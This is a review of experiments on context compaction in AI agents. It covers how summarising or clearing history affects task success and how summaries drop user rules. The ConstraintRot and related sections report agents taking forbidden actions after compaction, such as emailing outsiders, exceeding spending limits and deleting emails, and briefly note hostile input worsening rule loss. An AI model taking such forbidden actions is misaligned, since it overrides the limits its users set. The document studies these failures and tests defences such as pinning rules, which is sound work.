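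Many long-context tests also measure only part of an agent's work. *LEAPS* (2026) points out that three common ones, MRCR, GraphWalks and LongBench v2, test only recall. An agent also has to stick to its goal. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 preprint in which web agents completed 40 to 50% of tasks in short sessions and under 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. The information was still in the context, but the agents mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops.

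Shortening the history could raise an agent's success rate as well as lower it. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29%.

### Clearing against summarising

In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared two compaction methods with an agent that kept everything in its context. They tested all three versions of SWE-agent, an open coding agent, on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The first method replaced each tool result with a placeholder after ten further turns, where a turn is one action and its result. The second summarised 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. All three versions kept the original task description, and a run could last up to 250 turns. Each cell shows the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

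| Model | Keep everything | Clear tool results | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

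Both methods cut the cost by 40 to 57% in every row except the second, where the median run lasted 15 turns and the first summary would have come after 31. In the first four rows, neither method changed the solve rate by more than chance could explain. The solve rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning fell by 4 points with clearing and 9 with summaries, and both drops are statistically significant.

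Clearing was cheaper than summarising in four of the five rows, partly because the agent took more turns when it worked from summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with clearing and 50 with its full history. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 15% longer with summaries than with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up. They didn't test this directly, but one side experiment is consistent with it. When they asked the summarising model to add criticism and advice, the runs became longer still and the solve rate did not improve. The exception was Qwen3-32B without reasoning, where clearing made the runs 13% longer and summarising was cheaper.

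The summary calls made up at most 7.2% of the cost. Each one summarizes a new stretch of history in a separate request, so it can reuse very little of the cache.

The savings from clearing would be smaller at today's prices. This version clears one more result at every turn, so the ten turns after that result must be cached again each time. The following estimates assume that every turn adds the same number of tokens, that 84% of them are tool output (the share Lindenbauer and colleagues measured in a preliminary experiment) and that the cache never misses. With cached reads at a tenth of the input price, a call with clearing costs more than one without until about turn 134. At Fable 5.2's ratio of a fortieth, it costs more until about turn 536, which is more than twice the experiment's turn limit. Some of the published savings also reflect Qwen3-32B's pricing, which had no discount for cached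 input. A harness that clears in large batches, as OpenCode does, avoids most of the expense of caching turns again.

The right number of turns to keep depends on the harness. When Lindenbauer and colleagues tested another coding agent, OpenHands, on 50 issues, a ten-turn window hurt performance badly, and clearing matched summarising only after they widened the window to 58 turns. They think this is because OpenHands leaves failed attempts at a command in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful material.

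They also combined the methods, clearing from the start and summarising only after 53 turns had built up. On 50 issues with Qwen3-Coder, this cost 7% less than clearing alone and 11% less than summarising alone. The summarising model received the original tool results instead of the placeholders, so clearing removed nothing from its input. When they reused the settings from the experiments on each method alone, the combination cost more, because it summarised too often and both clearing and summarising broke the cache.

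### Resuming from a tenth of the history

*CompAct-Bench* compares how well different models summarise an agent's history, keeping the agent that continues from the summary the same. It has 79 web-search questions, 96 software issues and 25 office tasks. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding, and GPT-5.5 Codex for office work. It had already solved each task in three out of three attempts. The experimenters took one successful run per task and cut it off after 25, 50 or 75% of its actions. The model being tested then summarised the history, revising the summary until it was close to 10% of the original length in characters. The agent continued from the summary, with the original instructions and any files as they were at the cut. It had three attempts, each limited to the number of actions the original run took after that point.

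The agent succeeded in 56.7% of attempts on average across twelve compactors. It succeeded most often with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%, 95% confidence interval 62.0–74.5%), followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash (65.5%). It succeeded least often with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%, 95% confidence interval 40.0–52.5%). The intervals for the highest and lowest scores do not overlap, so the choice of compactor affects task success.

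The timing of the cut affected search and coding in opposite ways. The columns without history come from a control in which the agent received the task and the current files but no summary.

| Run completed before the cut | Search, no history | Search, summary | Coding, no history | Coding, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.9% | 52.9% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 42.6% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
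| 75% | 7.4% | 34.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

A coding agent's edits stay on disk, so a late cut to its history leaves most of the work in place. At the 75% mark, an agent with no history solved 71.9% of the issues if it had the edited files and 15.6% if it had to start from the original code. Across all stages, the success rate with summaries was 86.9% when the agent had edited a file before the cut and 53.0% when it hadn't. At the 25% mark, when few edits existed, the summary did not help.

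A search agent has nothing on disk, so everything it has learned must pass through the summary. Summaries added between 26 and 27 points at every stage, while the agent's chance of finding the answer from scratch fell with later cuts because they left it fewer actions. Late summaries had more findings to pass on, but they helped the agent no more than early ones.

Success on office tasks showed no steady trend. It was highest after a cut at the halfway point, but each stage had only eight or nine tasks, so this could easily be chance.

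### The missing control

*CompAct-Bench* reports no control in which the agent continues with its full history under the same limit on actions. Without one, the three successes out of three do not show that compaction cut success from 100% to 56.7%.

Such a control might score anywhere from about 50% to 100%, because an uncompacted agent that repeats the rest of a task doesn't take the same number of actions each time. If the number varies by chance, up to half of the new attempts could be longer than the recorded one, and the benchmark would count those as failures. The original three runs had no limit on actions, since the limit comes from one of them.

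The results suggest that the limit on actions had a large effect. Depending on the type of task, 92 to 98% of failed attempts used every available action. Successful attempts used a median of 86% of their allowance in coding, 93% in office work and 55% in search, so the limit was looser in search. Comparisons between the twelve compactors remain fair because all of them worked under the same limits, and the comparison with no history is also fair.

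The coding histories were also very short, averaging 2,300 to 5,500 tokens at the cut. No product would compact at that length. A 10% target leaves a few hundred tokens, or about a paragraph. Cim and colleagues found that models free to choose the length turned a history of about 2,000 tokens into a summary nearly half as long, so a 10% target is much harsher than normal for histories this short. The search histories averaged 8,200 to 29,300 tokens and the office histories 41,200 to 90,000. Within each type of task, longer histories were no harder to compact than shorter ones, but the benchmark has no histories near the 900,000 tokens at which a harness might compact in a million-token window.

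### Two ways for a summary to fail

More often, agents fail because the summary omits something they had already found. They look for it again and run out of actions. In one coding task from *CompAct-Bench*, the agent had diagnosed a bug and found an existing function that would fix it, but had not yet changed any files. Eight of the twelve summaries named the function, and four of these led to a fix. The other four left it out, and all of them led to failure. Finding the function again took half of the agent's eight remaining actions.

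The second route starts when a summary distorts what the agent found. One search question asked about a school with a Latin name, formed by merging a girls' and a boys' school. Just before the compaction point, the agent had come across Emmanuel College, which fits the merger but has a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent kept looking and found the right school. One summary presented the college under the heading "Answer Identified", and after reading it the agent submitted the wrong answer within two actions. Summaries from ten of the twelve compactors led mostly to wrong answers on this question.

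A summary can contain every relevant fact and still mislead the agent about what it has already decided. Another question was about an article with seven authors. The agent had found a promising article but moved on after noticing that it had eight. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three ruled the article out and one only noted the mismatch, and the agent succeeded with all four. The other eight presented the article as still a possible answer, and with five of these the agent used up all 39 of its remaining actions. The twelve summaries would have scored about equally on a test that only counted retained facts.

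Statistics from the failed attempts are consistent with this. The agent repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary lacked an important fact. A guess presented as a conclusion appeared in 57% of the failures that ended early and 46% of those that ran out of actions. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and the experimenters checked only some of them by hand. The analysis also leaves out successful attempts, so it can't show how often an agent succeeds despite the same errors.

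In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that omissions made up an even larger share of compaction failures, about 90% in their runs. In one case of distortion, the original instruction was to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone, but the instruction in the summary was to remove them everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed.

Their system catches some of these errors before the agent acts on them. While one copy of the model writes the summary, the agent continues with its full history, usually for two to four steps. A model acting as judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent needed in those steps and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary. This raised success over ordinary compaction at the same thresholds by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp,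 a set of hard web-search questions. Letting the agent continue without the check saved time but didn't clearly improve accuracy, so the improvement seems to come from the repairs.

This is better evidence that faulty summaries cause failures than labels attached afterwards are, because the agent and the tasks stayed the same. However, the conditions were extreme, with models of 9 and 36 billion parameters and coding histories that triggered compaction at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues also compare their system only with ordinary compaction, so the gains don't show how close its performance comes to that of an agent with its full history.

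*T1* (2026) reports repeated work on a larger scale, caused by a wrong setting during a training run. With that setting, 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, and the harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. The agents redid completed work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Lost information may also have lengthened some runs in *The Complexity Trap*, where another possible cause is that summaries hide signs of failure.

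### Later compaction on longer tasks

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on three benchmarks with tasks that take hours: PaperBench, in which the agent reimplements the methods of a machine-learning paper; PostTrainBench, in which it has up to ten hours to improve a small language model; and ProgramBench. The OpenCode harness compacted at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the agent's own model wrote the summaries. The table shows the average number of compactions per run.

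| Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| 200,000 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 260,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 380,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For Opus, this is close to a comparison with no compaction, because it averaged less than one compaction per run at the highest threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly level. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compacted too rarely to show whether the threshold mattered.

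Salle and colleagues tested three papers from PaperBench, two programs from ProgramBench and six combinations of model and target from PostTrainBench, with two runs for each task and setting. Each average is therefore based on only six runs for PaperBench and four for ProgramBench, so a loss of several points could go unnoticed. On PostTrainBench, the results varied too much to support any conclusion. The averages also exclude runs that produced no valid submission, although every PaperBench run produced one.

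The cause of Codex's drop is uncertain too. Its average of 27.7 compactions reflects a few very long runs in which the agent repeatedly ran the same tests and reread files. Compaction may have caused those loops, but an agent that is stuck for some other reason also fills its context and compacts more often. Across all the benchmarks, Codex's scores declined from about eight compactions onward, while GPT-5.4's held up after 16 or more. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write and use summaries better, or that models with million-token windows were trained more on continuing from summaries. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

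### Who writes the summary, and from what

Salle and colleagues also compared compaction methods at the 160,000-token threshold. None clearly beat the default, in which the agent's model summarises its own history. Adding tool-output clearing made little difference on PaperBench, in line with *The Complexity Trap*.

Three other changes lowered PaperBench scores, but only for some models. Saving the full history to a file lowered Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24 but left Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 near their default scores. When the harness removed the model's older written reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6 and Codex showed no loss. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4 again fell to 0.43 and Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus 4.6's change was within the margin of error. The cheaper summary priced earlier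 saved 8 cents per compaction on Fable 5.2, which would not justify a loss of 16 to 20 points.

Salle and colleagues suggest that Opus may have been able to work from Haiku's summaries because both models come from Anthropic. The results of *CompAct-Bench* offer little support for this as a general rule. On its office tasks, where an OpenAI model did the work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked tenth of the twelve compactors at 20%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came first at 56%. The ranking is rough because it is based on only 25 tasks. A developer who wants to use a cheaper compactor has to test it with the model that will continue the work.

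### Why the results differ

*CompAct-Bench* suggests that compaction is very damaging, while Salle and colleagues found it almost harmless for two of their models. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, because the agents in *CompAct-Bench* are newer than any that Salle and colleagues used.

One difference is how much text the agent had left after compaction. *CompAct-Bench* limited every summary to a tenth of the length of an already short history. OpenCode's prompt does not specify a summary length, and each summary replaced at least 160,000 tokens.

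The agents in the two experiments also had different chances to recover lost information. In *CompAct-Bench*, a few actions spent on finding it could turn a success into a failure. Salle and colleagues gave their agents six to ten hours, enough time to reread files and repeat a test. An omission that causes a failure in *CompAct-Bench* may therefore only make a run longer and more expensive in their experiment. They compare scores but not costs, so their comparison would not show the added expense.

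The third difference is where the agent's progress is stored. In all three of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, it stays on disk as code, data or trained models. The most similar condition in *CompAct-Bench* is coding with a cut at the 75% mark, where the average success rate was 86.1% despite the tight limit. Results were much worse on the search tasks in *CompAct-Bench*, which leave nothing on disk.

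Even without files, the damage from compaction depends on how much of the history the task requires. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which an agent built on GPT-5 used compaction to read long inputs. The agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer depends on a few documents, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line.

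## Experiments on instructions lost in compaction

An agent can complete its task after a compaction and still break a rule the user gave it. Most benchmarks of task success would miss this because they score only the finished work. Two test suites from summer 2026, CONPACT and ConstraintRot, check the rules themselves. Their results look much worse than those from real coding sessions, where summaries kept 81% of users' constraints.

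### Rules that are not part of the task

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Sarah by email that the user will be late, and adds "show me the draft before sending anything from now on". The email is the task, and it ends when the agent sends it. The added clause is a side constraint. The agent doesn't need it to write this email, but it applies to every later message in the session. Wang and colleagues, who use this example, divide side constraints into five kinds:

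- actions, such as never sending a message without approval
- information, such as keeping the user's phone number out of files
- process, such as searching the web before answering
- preferences between equally good answers, such as metric units
- output, such as replying only in bullet points

Salle and colleagues proposed that summarisers lose constraints because they keep what they need to continue the task. The rule about drafts fits this explanation, because an agent can go on writing and sending emails without the rule and needs it only to do so correctly. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly.

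### Retention in CONPACT

CONPACT (COMPINT in an earlier version) uses histories of about 100,000 tokens from three settings: an agent working with tools, an agent doing web research, and people chatting with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues built 50 histories for each setting and paired each with 15 side constraints, giving 750 cases per compactor and setting. In each case, they stated one constraint only once, in the first user message, and began it with "For the rest of this session". They then used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the compacted context still stated the constraint. A human who labelled 50 of the contexts without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts reached the same verdict on all 50.

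The table shows the percentage of constraints kept. GPT-5.4-mini had longer histories, of about 220,000 tokens, and at most 300 cases per setting.

| Compactor | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
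| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The suite's headline result is 17%, the average of these 24 figures. The first two methods keep almost nothing, the open models average 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, so the headline figure doesn't describe any actual compactor.

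The summarisation prompt can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's default prompt tells the summariser to keep anything helpful, while the version of Pi's prompt in CONPACT has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. With Pi's prompt, both models kept far more constraints in tool use and web research, but fewer in chat. This is possibly because each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations on similar subjects, and a summariser might assume that a rule from the first conversation no longer applies, however the rule is worded.

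Wang and colleagues also collected 126 coding histories in which the constraint was already part of the GitHub issue the agent was resolving. The best result was from gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt, which kept 28.6% of the constraints. The other open models kept 21 to 27%. So the low figures don't come only from inserting artificial rules.

### Length, position, repetition and wording

Retention falls as the history grows. It reached about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, compared with 36.3% for the best open-model setup at 100,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew, even though they had ten times as much material to cover. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for the short histories and 631 for the long ones, in line with what Cim and colleagues found about summary length.

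A constraint is also more likely to survive if the user states it late. The next table gives retention for gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt on tool-use histories.

| Where the user states the constraint | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle message | 70% | 57% |
| Last message | 81% | 80% |

Halving the history improved retention most for early constraints and hardly at all for late ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that retention depends on the distance between the constraint and the summary prompt, which comes at the end of the history.

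Constraints are more likely to survive compaction when they are repeated or emphasised. In chat histories, retention rose quickly over the first ten repetitions and levelled off at around thirty, which is more than most users would make. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of constraints in tool-use histories when they had no introductory phrase, 18.5% when they began with "For the rest of this session", and 22.0% when they began with "This is an important constraint". Using both phrases raised this only to 24.1%.

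### Rules that agents ignore even without compaction

To measure behaviour, Wang and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b a request that tested the constraint, along with two possible responses. Only one response complied, so random guessing would score 50%. The summaries in this table were written by gpt-oss-120b using Pi's prompt.

| What the model received | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
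| Full history without the constraint | 46.1% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| Full history with the constraint | 65.1% | 70.7% | 59.2% |
| Summary | 60.7% | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Summary, with the constraint added after it | 98.4% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

Compaction lowered compliance in all three settings, but keeping the full history did not reliably produce compliance either. Stating a constraint at the start of a 100,000-token history raised compliance by only 8 to 22 percentage points over never stating it. For two other open models, including the constraint in the full history made almost no difference, and both complied more often after compaction. On tool-use histories, Qwen3-30B complied 45.7% of the time with the full history and 59.8% with a summary written by gpt-oss-120b.

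A multiple-choice question is an artificial way to test an agent, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with six constraints and let the model write replies and call tools freely. The model complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history, 31.8% with a summary and 99.7% with the constraint added after the summary. It complied in 27.8% of cases when it never received the constraint, so compaction removed nearly all of the constraint's effect in this experiment.

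Models can stop obeying prohibitions in much shorter histories. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models a list of formatting rules early in a debugging session and asked for a long report later. With 20 extra tool descriptions in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this difference between prohibitions and requirements, while Gemma 4 31B followed almost all of its rules.

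In a later abstract, Gamage suggests that following a requirement leaves examples of it throughout the history, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no trace. If so, a summariser may also be more likely to drop prohibitions, since the history it reads doesn't show that they have affected the agent's work. Restating the rules restored compliance in Gamage's experiments, as it did in CONPACT.

### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

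ConstraintRot, introduced in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), tests whether agents take forbidden actions once compaction has removed the rule against them. In each of its nine scenarios, the agent receives a rule, does some ordinary work and is then asked to do something that would break the rule. In one scenario, the agent is told not to email anyone outside the company and is later asked to send a contract draft to an outside lawyer. A program checks the recipient in the agent's tool call, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

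The main experiment covered seven models and 1,323 episodes, with 189 in each of seven conditions. No agent broke the rule when it was visible. Agents broke it in 30% of episodes after one compaction and in 47% when they had never received it. The rate after compaction was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1. Each model's rate is based on only 27 episodes.

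An independent model judged whether the rule was still in the shortened context. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing and in none of the 90 where it was still there. These counts include episodes with hostile input. Chen ran a more direct test with GLM-5.1 and edited summaries. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens.

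The short contexts and single decision make a visible rule easier to obey. In the inbox reconstruction, agents sometimes deleted emails even when the rule was visible. The compaction, however, was harsher than usual because Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries. Lowering the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised the share that agents broke from 7% to 28%.

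### Swapping the summariser and the agent

To find out which of the two was responsible, Chen had three models write summaries for one another. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs per cell.

| Summary by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
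| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM-5.1 had seemed immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in about half of the runs when either of the other models wrote the summary, so its good record came from its own summaries. Replacing the summariser with GLM-5.1 reduced the rate to 13% or less for every agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, however, the rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. A cautious agent therefore prevents some failures, and Chen's conclusion that the summariser drives them and the agent does not is a little too strong.

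The kind of rule matters even more. Five of the nine scenarios involve an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on email in any language but English. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points on average. The other four involve norms that models already tend to follow, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and there the increase was 6 points. A model that has lost one of these norms may still refuse to break it because of its training, but its training doesn't cover a particular company's spending limit. A safety test that uses only widely shared norms would therefore underestimate how much compaction increases violations of an organisation's own rules.

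### Tests in existing frameworks

Chen also ran the scenarios in software that developers use to build agents, with 20 runs per setup. Adding a summarising step in LangGraph raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's violation rate from 0% to 65%. With LangMem's ready-made summariser, the rate was 95% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 70% for GLM-5.1. AutoGen's message buffer, which drops the oldest messages, removed the rule every time, and the agent broke it in all 20 runs. Chen also gave a finished summary to an agent in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the violation rate was 35%, but this did not test the library's own compaction.

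In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) replayed recorded sessions from AutoGen and OpenHands with limited room for history. Rules in a protected position, such as the system prompt, survived at every limit tested. When rules were placed among the task's ordinary messages, some disappeared, some came back in a weaker form, and some survived only because the software exceeded its limit. The recorded sessions would not have overflowed without the imposed limits, so the replay doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

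A separate test of behaviour found no unsafe action in 90 attempts, and Santos-Grueiro warns that a missing rule does not by itself make an agent act unsafely. This may conflict less with Chen's 38% than it appears to, because Chen chose requests that break the rule when carried out normally. An agent that has lost a ban on deleting release files does no harm unless its work gives it a reason to delete them. Similarly, in CONPACT's coding histories, agents picked the compliant response at least 80% of the time, even when the compaction method kept under 1% of the constraints.

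### Why the retention figures differ so much

Each figure in the next table describes the effect of one compaction. One comes from *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026), which ran Claude Code's summary prompt on 20 configurations of production agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another comes from the ProgramBench runs, where the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules against cheating.

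| Source | Summariser | Constraints | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Open models | Inserted into the first message | 9% |
| Chen | Several models, tight word limit | One rule per session | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | Open models | Written by the authors of coding issues | 21–29% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Inserted into the first message | 50% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safety rules in agent configurations | 53% |
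| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex | Three rules in the first message | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Models in Claude Code | Given by users during their work | 81% |

The choice of summariser probably explains most of the difference between 17% and 81%. The low figures come from small or older open models, and the high ones from models that people use in coding products. CONPACT's own results for web research range from about 1% to 98%, depending on the model and the prompt.

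An instruction's position probably matters too. In CONPACT, each constraint appears once, at the start, while users in real sessions give instructions throughout. For gpt-oss-120b, moving the constraint from the first message to the last raised retention from 36% to 80%. Whether the constraint is artificial seems to matter less, given how poorly the open models did on the coding issues.

The summaries kept 81% of constraints partly because of the kinds that Salle and colleagues counted. More than a third were feature requirements, which describe the product and would mostly fall outside CONPACT's definition. Without them, the summaries kept about 74%. They kept 64% of process instructions and scope exclusions, the kinds closest to Wang and colleagues' idea of a side constraint.

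The judges also applied different standards. Salle and colleagues accepted a constraint if the summary clearly implied it, but Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it as an instruction. History length is unlikely to explain the difference in results, and may even make it look smaller. Claude Code normally compacts when its context window of at least 200,000 tokens is nearly full, so many of the real sessions were probably longer than CONPACT's 100,000 tokens.

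The last three rows are the best guide for users of current coding agents. They suggest that one compaction loses between a fifth and a half of such instructions. The newest models may do better, but none of these experiments included them.

### Asking for a better summary

Wang and colleagues added an instruction to Anthropic's prompt telling the summariser to keep the user's constraints, and tested it on the chat histories. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, but most constraints still disappeared. The ProgramBench summaries also lost rules, even though OpenCode's prompt has an instruction to include constraints that should persist.

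*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide, lists several options for the content of a summary. One uses fixed headings, quotes constraints exactly and paraphrases the rest. In another, the harness checks the summary against a list of measured facts and asks once for a correction if something is missing, which takes an extra call. The same check could cover rules if the harness has a list of them.

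### Pinning the rule

Pinning the exact text of a rule bypasses the summariser. In ConstraintRot, this reduced violations from 30% to 0% across all seven models. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, which would cost less than 0.05 cents to write to the cache on Fable 5.2.

Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. When Chen gave them permitted requests of the same types, such as a purchase below the limit, the agents completed 99% of them, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned text caused no violations.

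Some designs already protect part of the context in this way. In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system prompt. The increase was 50 points for a user's instruction, 45 for an entry in the agent's memory and 33 for a rule in a tool result. Claude Code gives a project's main instruction file similar protection. A truncation method that kept the oldest turn also led to no violations, but only because the rule was in that turn, so it would not preserve an instruction that the user gave halfway through.

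Pinning works only for rules that the harness can quote. If a user rejects three drafts for being too formal, the agent should remember that preference, but the harness has no sentence to pin. Chen also found that hostile text in the material an agent reads can worsen the loss of rules, and that pinning does not stop every such attack.

### Finding the rules automatically

A harness can't pin an instruction from the conversation unless something identifies it as a rule. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a separate constraint extractor. It checks each new user message for instructions meant to last for the session and adds a one-sentence version of any it finds to a list. The harness attaches this list to the summary after each compaction. The extractor identified 90.3% of the constraints in chat, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in web research.

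It works better than a summariser, and is fast, because it reads one short message at a time and skips tool results. It takes 0.03 seconds in total for a web-research history with one user message, and about 13 seconds for a chat history with 257. Action constraints, the kind that would have mattered in Yue's inbox, had the lowest rate at 88.2%.

These percentages leave out some possible problems. The extractor may mistake other sentences for lasting rules, and a long list of those could restrict the agent for no reason. The list of rules only grows, so a user who first asks for approval before every email and later drops the requirement would leave two conflicting entries. The standard wording in CONPACT, "For the rest of this session", makes its constraints easier to recognise than constraints mentioned in passing. Because the extractor reads only the user's messages, it misses rules that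 reach the agent through a file or a tool.

Zerhoudi and colleagues apply a similar idea to an agent's stored knowledge. Their system sorts each line by type, treats safety rules differently from records of past events, and flags the result as unsafe if a rule is missing after compaction.

An agent may ignore rules even when all of them are in its context. In the inbox reconstruction, restating the rule prevented only a little more than half of the failures, a much weaker effect than pinning had in ConstraintRot. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends that software check each action against the rules before carrying it out, and that the harness stop if the full set of rules no longer fits in the context. A deletion tool that requires the user's approval would have protected Yue's emails whether or not the summary kept the instruction. Such checks work only for rules that a program can evaluate,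 so "ask before deleting" is easy to enforce, but "leave the old design alone unless there is a good reason" is not.

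## Experiments on repeated compaction

A long session goes through many compactions. Most harnesses build each summary on the previous one, so mistakes can carry over.

### How errors build up

The simplest error is omission. If one summary leaves out a rule, later summaries lack it too. A summary can also distort information. Chen and colleagues describe a web-search agent that was looking for a publication about sideshow performers, one of them 18 inches tall. The agent had identified this performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson. The agent then searched for the wrong man and never returned to the correct lead. Distortion is harder to notice than omission because neither the agent nor the next compactor has any reason to doubt the false statement.

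Wrong actions are the hardest errors to repair. An agent that acts on a faulty summary may edit the wrong file or send an email it shouldn't have sent. The history then records a real event, and correcting the summary afterwards doesn't undo the action.

### A constant rate of loss

If each item in the context has the same probability *q* of surviving a compaction, independently of the others, and lost items never return, the expected share left after *k* compactions is *q*ᵏ. Summaries of real coding sessions kept 81% of users' constraints through one compaction. At that rate, 53% would be left after three compactions, 35% after five and 12% after ten. Even a compactor that kept 95% of items each time would lose 40% of them over ten compactions.

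The ProgramBench runs of Salle and colleagues can test this model. A language model read every summary in a run and counted how many of the three rules against cheating were missing. The last column of the table assumes that every compaction keeps the same share as the first.

| Compaction | Rules missing, of 3 | Share kept | Share kept at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
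| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | under 0.01% |

The constant rate greatly overestimates the loss. The first compaction removed 31% of the rules, but the average number remaining then fell by only about 7% per compaction up to the tenth and about 5% after that. The 5% figure is rough because few runs had more than ten compactions.

One explanation is that the models differ widely. Across all compactions, summaries lacked an average of 2.73 of the three rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. A mixture of good and bad compactors loses many rules at first and few later, because most of the remaining rules are in the good compactors' summaries. If half of the runs kept 95% of their rules at each compaction and the other half kept 45%, the average would be 70% after one compaction and 30% after ten, close to the measured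 values.

However, each point in the table averages a different set of runs. The two OpenAI models compacted much more often than Opus, so the later averages come mostly from them. The number of missing rules would rise along the table even if no single run lost anything after its first compaction. The table shows what a typical late summary contains but doesn't show how fast a single run loses its rules.

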